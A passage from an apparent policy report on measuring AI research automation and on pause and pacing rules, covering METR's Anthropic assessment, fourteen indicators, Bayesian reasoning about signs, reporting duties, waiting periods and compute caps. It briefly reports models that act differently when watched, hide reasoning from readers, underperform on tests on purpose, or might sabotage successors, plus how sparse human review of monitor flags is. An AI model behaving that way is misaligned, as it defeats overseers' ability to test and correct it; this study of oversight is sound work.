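If the July models crossed the threshold, almost four months passed before METR said publicly that this was plausible. At double its old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time. It also finished training Model 3 and Model 4, which a pause triggered at the threshold might have prevented.

METR's eleven-week assessment accounts for much of the delay, but even an instant assessment would have lagged. Doubling a pace of 15 points a year adds only about 1.25 points a month, which is less than the difference between two versions of the same model. The faster pace has to continue for more than six months before the extra gain exceeds a one-off jump of 8 points. It takes several models to establish a new rate of progress, and a company produces only a few frontier models a year.

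A yearly average also hides the pace at the end of the year. Progress at a steady 1.9 times the old pace produces the same total gain over a year as progress that rises evenly from 1 to 2.8 times. METR warns that it may have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. By the time the average reaches 2x, the current pace may be well above that, as in Davidson's eighteen-month example.

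Outsiders wait even longer because they see a model only when the company releases or describes it. An outside body that tracked only public models in September could not have seen the evidence that persuaded METR. Regular access to internal scores would shorten the delay, but it would still take months to tell a faster trend from one model that scored well by chance.

### An outcome measured with benchmarks

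An outcome threshold is meant to avoid the problems of test scores by measuring how fast AI is actually progressing. Anthropic's threshold concerns "overall AI capabilities", but the published evidence is benchmark scores combined statistically into one line. Software or a language model can grade most of the tasks in those benchmarks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to such tasks and not extend to "messy" ones.

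The index therefore has all the weaknesses of individual tests, though in diluted form. Leaked answers on one benchmark have little effect on an average of many. But training aimed at automatically graded tasks in general would raise most of the benchmarks together, and averaging would not remove that effect. If Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast on gradable tasks but only slightly faster at choosing research questions, the index would show the same doubling as if overall progress had doubled.

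Growth in the AECI can also understate growth in real-world effects, as METR notes it sometimes has. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that AI's math scores have not been rising much faster, even while AI systems have been solving famous open problems. A benchmark can hide large advances when scores are near the maximum, and a percentage score on problems with known answers does not measure the value of solving one that nobody has solved.

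Some of the evidence METR saw was closer to a true outcome. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency, for instance, reduce the computing power a laboratory needs to train a model of a given quality, and they do not depend on a list of exam questions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public argument rested largely on the benchmark index.

### A delay without a trigger

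Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because its policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic did not set out a response in the filing and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and as "a demonstration of our belief" in them.

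In his introduction to the essay, he does not mention the research threshold. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. The six-week delay is therefore best understood as a decision by the company's leaders, even though it came in the same month as the crossing. No earlier Anthropic document set the length of the delay, and a rival with the same acceleration factor would have had no duty to delay.

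## Combining several measures of research automation

When METR judged Anthropic's pace in November, it used more than benchmark scores. A pause rule could also name several measures in advance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 in March 2026. They accept that none tracks research automation perfectly, but expect the measures to make up for each other's weaknesses. The measures can do this only if their errors have different causes.

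### Fourteen measures and when they move

Tests of ability are leading measures, because a model must be able to do a task before a laboratory can hand it over. Concurrent measures record how a laboratory works now, and lagging measures record the effects of automation, above all faster progress. Chan, Padarath and colleagues use only the labels "leading" and "lagging", and they count many of their measures as lagging because these record automation that has already happened. A separate concurrent group is useful for a pause rule because staff may change how they work well before anyone can confirm a change in the pace of progress.

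| Measure | When it moves | What it captures | How it can mislead | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Leading | What models can do alone | Leaked answers, saturation, choice of harness | Companies, outside testers |
| Controlled trials of people, AI, and both together | Leading | Whether people still add anything | Results vary with the participants' skill and the tasks | Companies, or outsiders who can recruit experts |
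| Misalignment tests | Leading | Tendency to cheat, deceive or sabotage | Models may recognise the test | Companies, outside testers |
| Staged sabotage | Leading | Share of planned subversion that monitoring catches | Leaves open whether models would try it unprompted | Companies |
| Staff surveys | Concurrent | Reported use of AI and gains in speed | People misjudge their own gains | Companies, with outside survey designers |
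| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Concurrent | Who really settles training runs and releases | Staff may play down AI's part | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Time records | Concurrent | Hours spent doing research or directing and checking AI | Miss mental effort and thinking away from the screen | Companies |
| Defects in AI output | Concurrent | Errors that get past review | Checks may catch human errors better than AI errors | Companies |
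| Subversion incidents | Concurrent | Real attempts to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Undetected attempts go uncounted | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Permission lists | Concurrent | What AI may do without approval | Practice may differ from policy | Companies |
| Use of computing power | Concurrent | Share that goes to internal AI agents | Also moves with efficiency and customer demand | Companies; outsiders roughly |
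| Capital share | Concurrent | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Also rises with bigger training runs or dearer chips | Companies; governments in confidence |
| Headcount and spread of performance | Lagging | Whether AI is replacing researchers | Headcount may hold up until automation is almost complete | Companies; outsiders from public profiles |
| Compute efficiency | Lagging | Fall in computing power needed for a fixed score | Shares the tests' faults and doesn't identify the cause | Companies; outsiders roughly |

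The controlled trials compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI, whereas METR's developer trials compared only work with and without AI. If people with AI outperform AI alone, people still add something. This advantage shows that human checking improves the AI's work if the person mainly checks it, but not if the two split the tasks and work in parallel.

Some tests would give more warning than others. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange tests of AI research as a ladder that starts with engineering, then moves up to conducting experiments, proposing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Realistic ones would need a laboratory's code, data and records of past experiments, which are either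 secret or public enough to leak into training data. They suggest timing how fast models climb from one rung to the next as a partial substitute, but they warn that evidence about the upper rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation.

Records of how researchers spend their time are the most direct of the concurrent measures. Software would sort what is on researchers' screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI agents and reviewing their output. A large shift towards instructing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation, and no benchmark can provide that evidence. The obstacles are privacy and the need to write the software.

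Accounting data are easier to get but harder to interpret. A laboratory that spends \$1 billion on research staff and \$4 billion on research computing has a capital share of 80%. If AI agents take over half the staff's work and the laboratory spends the savings on running them, the share rises to 90%. If the laboratory keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget for a larger training run, the share rises to 89%. Records of how the laboratory uses its computing power would distinguish the two cases, because most of the extra spending goes to internal agents only in the first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues intend the measures to correct one another in this way.

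Several popular counts are no longer useful. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic by November. A share that high behaves like a saturated benchmark. An increase from 90% to 99% is only nine points, but AI goes from writing nine lines for each human line to writing 99. They add that the relationship between such counts and research progress is uncertain.

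Pistillo and colleagues would rather measure whether people still control the work. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, as American airports already do with their screeners, using images of fake weapons. They also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a person fixing the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

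### What agreement among signs is worth

A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its models are near the automation threshold, and it watches for signs. Each sign appears 70% of the time when the threshold is near and 30% of the time when it is not. Seeing one multiplies the odds that the threshold is near by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If $n$ signs appear and their errors are independent, the chance $P$ that the threshold is near satisfies

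$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{n}.$$

Each sign that appears multiplies the odds by about 2.3, so one sign raises the chance from 20% to about 37%, two raise it to 58% and three to 76%. Each sign that fails to appear divides the odds by the same amount. If two signs are present and one is absent, the chance is therefore 37%, the same as for a single sign with no others to check.

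Whoever writes the rule has to decide how many signs must appear before development halts. With three independent signs, the choice looks like this:

| Halt when | Chance of halting if the threshold is near | Chance of halting if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| At least one sign appears | 97% | 66% |
| At least two appear | 78% | 22% |
| All three appear | 34% | 3% |

The right row depends on how bad each mistake is. The developer from the first section halts at a 10% chance. The chance is 2% if none of the three signs appears, 9.7% if only one does, and 37% if two do, so this developer should adopt the two-sign rule. It also shouldn't continue without measuring, because its starting estimate of 20% is already over its limit. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs a chance above 50% to halt, which requires all three signs.

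Lagging measures offer stronger evidence but take longer. If a sign based on the pace of progress appeared 95% of the time when a laboratory had crossed the threshold and only 5% of the time otherwise, seeing it would raise the chance of a crossing from 20% to 83%, more than three of the weaker signs would together. But it may take months to confirm, as Anthropic's doubling did. Using leading signs to start an investigation, and to halt particularly risky work in the meantime, would lose less time than waiting for every kind of measure to agree.

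### Errors that the signs share

The 76% figure assumes that the three signs are independent. If all three come from the same benchmarks, a fault in the benchmarks will produce all three at once. The second and third signs then add no information, and the chance stays near 37%.

Most real sets of measures fall somewhere in between. One simple way to model this is to assume that the signs all repeat a single reading with some probability, and are otherwise independent. The table gives the resulting chance that the threshold is near when every sign has appeared.

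| Chance that all the signs repeat one reading | Three signs | Ten signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 44% |
| 20% | 56% | 40% |
| 50% | 44% | 38% |
| 100% | 37% | 37% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of a common source removes much of the benefit of having three signs. As the column for ten signs shows, more agreement does not always justify more confidence. Ten independent signs that each appear 70% of the time would all appear together only about 3% of the time, even with the threshold near. When all ten do appear, a common source becomes the more likely explanation, and ten signs from one source provide only as much evidence as one. Adding measures is therefore a poor substitute for finding out what the existing ones have in common.

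Several of the 14 measures overlap because they can use the same tasks. Compute efficiency is measured at a fixed score on a test, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that every benchmark could in principle also be used in a controlled trial. A laboratory could therefore use one set of tasks to report two leading measures, a test result and a trial result, and one lagging measure, an efficiency gain. If its models had become unusually good at automatically graded work, all three would rise.

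Other measures share different faults. Surveys and records of high-stakes decisions both depend on what staff believe and are willing to admit. Capital share and the use of computing power both come from a company's accounts, and a very large training run changes both. The 14 measures therefore provide about four kinds of evidence: task scores, staff opinions, logs of work and accounts. One measure of each kind would probably be more useful than four of the same kind. Even these four kinds are not fully independent. Employees who have just read that a new model broke a record may rate its help more highly, and Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads.

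### An audit of the public evidence

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, found that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions, and audited the data instead. The audit runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems and 27 sources. Of its 71 quantitative results, 52 come from METR's January task set.

Costa expresses that concentration as a single number, using a formula that economists apply to market share. If $s_i$ is the share of results from source $i$, the effective number of sources is

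$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

METR's share is 73%, and the square of that, about 0.54, makes up nearly all of the sum of squared shares. The effective number of sources is therefore 1.85. Sixteen sources contributed at least one result, but the record is about as concentrated as if two equal sources had produced all of it.

METR's 52 results share their tasks, test procedures and curve-fitting method. A mistake in any of these could move many of the results in the same direction, so a forecaster who counted them as 52 separate confirmations would be far too confident. Costa does not blame METR, which made the audit possible by carefully documenting its own limits. The formula counts the sources of results but does not measure whether their errors are related, so it would count two laboratories that used the same benchmark as separate sources.

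The audit also found that only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. All 35 systems with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Telling whether a faster trend came from better research or from more chips requires both figures for the same models.

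Costa selected the sample for the original forecast, so the percentages describe that record and not the whole field. The sample also leaves out private company data, which may be much denser. In a further review of 56 sources, Costa identified 16 kinds of measurement and found none that could replace the rest. Remedies include repeat measurements by several laboratories and a fixed panel of open models that testers would rerun on each new version of a test. The panel would show how a score on the old version translates to the new one, which would help with a problem described in an earlier section.

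### One set of data, two readings

Experts might disagree even with better data. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views fell into two camps at a July 2025 CSET workshop, which included people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. One camp expected rapid automation leading to extremely capable systems, and the other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some key areas.

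The camps disagreed about how research works. Some expected AI to do a growing share of the work, with each gain speeding up the next as AI overcomes bottlenecks. Others also expected AI's share to grow, but thought the extra effort would yield too little new capability to keep the process going. A third group thought a few tasks would resist automation and limit the pace, as in the bottleneck formula. A fourth expected people to keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and that AI can't yet do.

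People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software tools and predict that models would catch up quickly once the tools improved. As AI takes over more research tasks, one side sees the start of a feedback loop, while the other sees AI finishing the tasks that are easiest to specify and grade, and expects progress to stall on the rest.

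Two experts can see the same signs, reason correctly, and still end up further apart. If both start at a 20% probability that the threshold is near, their estimates then depend on how they interpret each sign. The first believes, as before, that a sign appears 70% of the time when the threshold is near and 30% of the time when it is not. The second agrees on the 70% but thinks rising scores mostly reflect easily graded tasks, and so expects the same sign 60% of the time even when the threshold is far away. After one sign, the first expert is at 37% and the second at 23%. After three independent signs, they are at 76% and 28%. The gap comes from their disagreement about how often the signs would appear if the threshold were far away.

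Toner and colleagues conclude that new data on automation may not resolve these disputes, and that an intelligence explosion (a sharp AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less) may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The workshop took place before the coding agents of 2026, and much evidence has arrived since. But new data led to a similar dispute in November, about whether Anthropic's index showed a lasting doubling or a one-off jump.

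Some measures should still distinguish these scenarios better than others. If people keep having to take on new kinds of hard-to-automate work, time records would show it, and Toner and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that human researchers will remain necessary. The explosion and the fizzle are harder to tell apart because AI's share of the work rises in both. They differ in how much progress that work yields, which only a lagging measure can detect. Despite their differences, the workshop participants agreed that the data were worth collecting.

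People writing a pause rule must therefore agree on how to interpret the measures as well as which ones to use. If they only agree to monitor ten indicators and leave the interpretation for later, each side will be able to use the same readings to support its own position.

### What companies would have to report

The evidence least tied to benchmarks is the hardest for outsiders to see. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but companies keep their time records, permission lists and research budgets private. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate test scores as low in commercial sensitivity, but rate computing power use and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive. For the sensitive measures, they suggest confidential reports to government, perhaps with industry-wide totals published.

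A company that collects all its own measures might understate automation for fear of government intervention, which would bias every figure in the same direction. In the earlier example, three agreeing signs with a 20% chance of a common source gave 56%. A fourth sign with the same weakness would leave the figure at 56%, whereas removing the common source would raise it to 76%. Checking some of the numbers a company already reports may therefore be more useful than asking for additional ones.

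Voluntary reports also tend to be hard to compare because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, each company uses its own metrics. Anthropic gives the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI says that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday, and no one can convert one figure into the other. Toner and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to collect much of this information and some incentive to release whatever supports the story they tell investors. Outside review helps, but while it is voluntary, it depends on the company's consent. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway through METR's assessment of Anthropic.

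Alan Chan is also the first author of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that much of the necessary data will exist only inside the companies. Existing reporting laws either cover internal use of AI poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, which would help to estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, detect when one begins and judge whether people still have control.

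Detecting the onset calls for familiar measures, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Estimating the likelihood calls for something no benchmark contains. It depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce. The next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last one, and twice the workforce is there to supply it, so it takes

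$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long. At $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. At $r = 0.8$, each takes 19% longer than the last, and progress fades.

The paper cites central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but with substantial uncertainty, and a shortage of computing power or data could still slow progress. A better estimate of $r$ requires knowing how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers. Test scores don't measure that split, and a regulator who wanted advance notice of an explosion would find the spending data more useful than another benchmark.

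Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest that governments consider placing independent evaluators inside some AI companies to audit or supervise their research. They compare this with American regulation of nuclear power and banking. These evaluators could check the logs behind a reported figure and notice changes in working practices without waiting for a model's release. That would reduce the delay and the shared error, provided the company could not choose what the evaluators saw. The researchers would reserve the strictest requirements for companies at the frontier of AI research ability or past some meaningful threshold of it, so someone would still have to decide where that threshold lies.

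Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force and quickly write a first reporting standard. Companies would report directly to government, publish the figures in the safety documents that state laws already require, or both, and outsiders would check the figures. Besides the figures on planted flaws and response times, companies would list the decisions reserved for people, such as starting a large training run, and every time an AI agent made one of those decisions anyway.

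Compulsory reporting has drawbacks. Some workshop participants with experience in government told CSET that companies were willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what is shared and lock in a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. For example, if a law had required companies to report the share of their code written by AI, Anthropic's figure would now be above 90%, with little room to rise.

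## The case for simple thresholds, and pacing rules that need none

The main advantage of a benchmark threshold is that a company has much less room to argue about one score on a public test than about what ten indicators add up to. Most of the objections in the earlier sections don't undermine this advantage. A pause rule has to bind people who would rather not pause, so a poor measure that they can't reinterpret may stop them sooner than a good measure that is open to interpretation.

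### What a crude line has going for it

Self-interest can lead a developer to halt much too late. Suppose that, for society as a whole, halting too late is nine times as bad as halting too early. Under the first section's cost rule, a developer should then halt at a 10% chance that its model is past the threshold. But the developer bears the whole cost of a needless halt in lost revenue, while most of the harm from a late one falls on other people. An honest, well-informed developer could count only a ninth of that harm, in which case it would treat the two mistakes as equally bad and carry on until the chance reaches 50%.

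If a needless halt counts as a loss of 1, continuing at a 40% chance has an expected loss of 3.6 and halting has an expected loss of 0.6, so the developer's decision to continue adds 3.0. A crude threshold that triggers a halt much too early, at a 5% chance, adds only 0.5. A badly placed threshold can therefore do less damage than an expert judge with the wrong incentives.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a decision made under this kind of pressure. Safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Rodriguez attributes the release to competition, because every week a company holds back, rivals can win its customers,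 investors and best researchers. A threshold score fixed beforehand would not have removed that pressure, but releasing the model anyway would have visibly breached the threshold.

A public threshold also lets rivals check on one another, at least for released models, because any of them can run the test. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a related point about limits on computing power. Such limits apply equally to every company, so a government can't easily use them to punish one it dislikes. If a company bribes officials to overlook a breach, investigators can compare the limit with the records, whereas nobody can prove that an expert's judgement was biased. The same reasoning applies to a fixed score.

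The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests that concrete thresholds might also allow compromise, since some of the dispute over slowing AI comes from different predictions of how much acceleration is possible. Someone who expects models to stall at week-long tasks can accept a rule that halts development at two-month tasks without expecting to give anything up.

### Which failures a conservative line repairs

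A conservative threshold is set so low that any dangerous model would almost certainly exceed it, as with Davidson's ten research tasks. It works well even if success on research-engineering tests overstates ability at real research. Models will then cross the threshold early, but whoever chose it has already accepted that.

A low threshold partly makes up for jaggedness, the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks. In the earlier example, Model A made coding 12 times as fast and Model B only 4 times, yet B sped up research more. A threshold of 3 times would trigger a pause for both. No threshold on a coding test helps if the danger comes from a model that codes badly, though that seems unlikely for research automation.

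Saturation is also a smaller problem for a low threshold, because models cross it while the benchmark still separates stronger models from weaker ones. But once every new model scores near 100%, the score is the same whether or not the safeguards are adequate, so a rule that pauses development at a benchmark score needs some other condition for resuming it.

A low threshold does little to stop a developer who wants a low score. On ARC Prize's standard software, Astra scored above 35% at five of its six effort settings and 17.5% at the other, so a developer could get under even a cautious-looking 20% threshold by choosing that setting. Models that fail on purpose are a harder case. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks and testing it again, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs that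 the company trained the model to underperform. Both checks need access to the company's internal systems, so an outsider with only the public test would have to give up the independence that made the score attractive.

The biggest problem is that models may already have passed a conservative threshold. One proposal is to halt at a time horizon of two months, or about 330 working hours. A consistent error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a cautious rule would use about 143 hours. If measurement and safeguards together take six months, horizons that double every 3.6 months would grow 3.2-fold in that time, so the threshold would fall to about 45 hours. The best models had reached roughly a working week by September 2026, according to a third-hand figure. With these margins, the rule would have triggered a halt that autumn. A threshold could still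 be set well above today's models, but its supporters couldn't claim that it is cautious.

### Lines that someone has to judge

Several proposals keep the link between ability and action but leave the decision to people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defines pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. According to NDTV Profit, a business news site that summarised the essay, he favours checkpoints. Once a model crossed a set capability threshold, its developer would have to show that it was safe in specified ways before developing it further or deploying it. Development would stop only if the evidence fell short. An error in the threshold would do less harm, since a safe model that crossed it too early could still pass. But the hard judgement would then be whether the model is safe, and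 safety is no easier to measure than ability.

In a later essay, Amodei proposes letting government block releases, internal use and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process. Lifland supports this power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, and he trusts companies even less than government to weigh the risks they create.

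IFP calls its proposal "if-then" pacing. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, government would encourage it to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would write the thresholds with advice from AI companies, chip makers and evaluators such as METR and Apollo. IFP does not argue that automation yet justifies moving resources, and a breach would only "trigger consideration" of doing so. Companies could therefore negotiate again when they cross a threshold, which is when they have most to lose.

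AI Futures Project goes furthest in replacing tests with judgement. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible catastrophe. Government would combine the estimates in a weighted average, with the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay under a limit. The group's illustrative limit is about 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance of disaster would be

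$$1-(1-0.01)^{3\times 18} \approx 42\%,$$

close to the 40% that the group thinks the United States might achieve alone, against 75% at full speed. If the slowdown stretched the same period to 30 months, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. AI Futures Project calls its limit enormously high and contrasts it with aviation, where American rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

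Whether a company exceeds a limit on estimated risk depends heavily on who does the estimating. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company must slow down. If someone who agrees with the second assessor replaces the third, the average is 0.4%. The CSET workshop's two camps could easily differ by that much. AI Futures Project still considers a well-run limit of this kind the ideal, because it would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for going slower, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors to give low estimates.

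By November the group's blog carried a sharper warning about using such judgements now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises rules that require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for the safety of a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under strong pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Blocking deployment also doesn't stop a spy from stealing the training method from a company with poor security and building the dangerous model elsewhere. The rules would also give companies less reason to deploy models publicly or test them on risky tasks, so outsiders would know less about what the models can do.

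The blogger thezvi has a similar worry about Amodei's proposals for risk reports and testing. He supports them but doesn't see how they could be enforced. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI safety law and keeps another for its own use.

### Waiting periods and caps on computing power

Other rules restrict the process of research, so in principle nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous. Amodei recommends requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and according to The Straits Times, Amodei said the company might lengthen the period over time.

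A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models. Suppose a company's first new model takes four months to build and each successor takes half as long as the one before. Six generations would take a little under eight months. With a 75-day wait after each, and no progress during the waits, they would take about 23 months. If every generation took four months, the same waits would stretch 24 months to 39. The rule nearly triples the time taken in the runaway case and adds about 60% in the steady one. AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI progress will run away might accept such a rule, since they would expect it to change little.

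People and older models continue the research during the wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that six generations with 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, on the generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. Lifland's simulations allow for continued research and produce much shorter delays. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day rule that applied to every incremental model from January 2027 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of wide distributions. He estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks, as Anthropic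 did in November, delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

In the summer, AI Futures Project had already suggested that companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. The public might then get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, and models able to sabotage their successors would have less chance to do so. Westover suggests six months.

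Pacing rules can also cap computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with a few exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because the safety research is published, auditors don't have to separate it from capability research. A company that used the published share to improve its models would be sharing those improvements with its competitors. The group would start the safety share at about 5% while regulators learned how the rule worked. A government could effectively pause development by raising the customer share to 100%.

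In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) observes that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but they are also easy to game. For instance, a company could pay a customer to generate training data on the company's own models and then buy the data back. AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Amodei, too, thinks companies could get around limits on computing power more easily than assessments of how models behave.

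A cap written as a percentage also loosens as a company grows. Suppose a laboratory that now uses 60% of its computing power for research has to cut that to 5%. If its chips triple each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, its research computing will be back to today's level in about two years and three months. Westover's alternative, a ceiling of zero or of 10% of what companies spend on AI research at the end of 2026, would not rise as companies grow.

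AI Futures Project's own criticism of a constant percentage is that it gains most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when speed is riskier and models can help with safety research. A waiting period does better on this point because it slows progress more when models are more capable.

### An index as a dial

The group proposes adjusting the percentage instead of keeping it fixed. Government would measure each company's best models, including unreleased ones, with something like Epoch's capabilities index, preferably with some private benchmarks added to make it harder to game. It would then tighten or loosen the shares of computing power according to how fast the models were improving, so the index would help set the limits instead of triggering a pause.

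This reduces the damage from measurement error. Suppose a simple rule cuts a company's research computing in proportion to its acceleration factor, so that a company improving twice as fast as before keeps half. (The rule is only an illustration.) Compare it with a rule that halts development at a factor of 2:

| Measured acceleration factor | Halt at 2 | Research computing allowed under the dial |
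|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Continue | 67% |
| 1.9 | Continue | 53% |
| 2.0 | Halt | 50% |
| 2.8 | Halt | 36% |

METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under the switch, the outcome depends entirely on where the true value lies in that interval. Under the dial, the company would have lost between a third and two-thirds of its research computing, and arguing the estimate down from 2.0 to 1.9 would have gained it three percentage points. The first setting doesn't have to be right, because the limit can be adjusted after each measurement. By Greenblatt's estimate of how much computing power matters to research, cutting it to 53% would lower a factor of 1.9 only to about 1.4, because people and better models would still contribute. The limit would then tighten again after the next measurement.

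The dial is still slow to respond because the index is. It takes more than six months to distinguish a doubled pace from a one-off jump, so early adjustments would partly reflect chance and could come too late for a sudden acceleration. If the benchmarks mostly test work that software can grade, the dial would also respond too little to faster progress on other kinds of work.

### Where thresholds come back

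A waiting period can still require measurement, because Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities" and someone has to define "significantly". Suppose it means five index points above the best model that has already served its waiting period. Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year amounts to about 4.8 points in 60 days and 7.2 in 90. A company releasing small, frequent updates could therefore keep that pace under a 60-day rule without ever waiting, but a 90-day rule would hold it back. If the rule compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, a company could advance in four-point steps indefinitely without waiting. A much smaller margin would not help much, because two versions of the same model can differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points.

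Anthropic's 14-day rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". This is broader, but someone must still decide which models qualify. The rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as exempt work and what counts as capability research. Under AI Futures Project's longer lag, auditors would decide this by examining what the models were doing, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

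The starting date raises the same problem. In the summer, AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin around when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. The group warned that by the time people agreed that AI had reached that milestone, it might already have passed more dangerous ones. Its members' median forecasts for the date ranged from 2027 to 2030.

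Amodei's limit on how far democracies can slow down is also a threshold, since he ties it to their lead over China. People estimate that lead from benchmarks too. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

### Stopping without a signal

If no signal is reliable, the most direct response is to stop now. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any company's waiting period could last.

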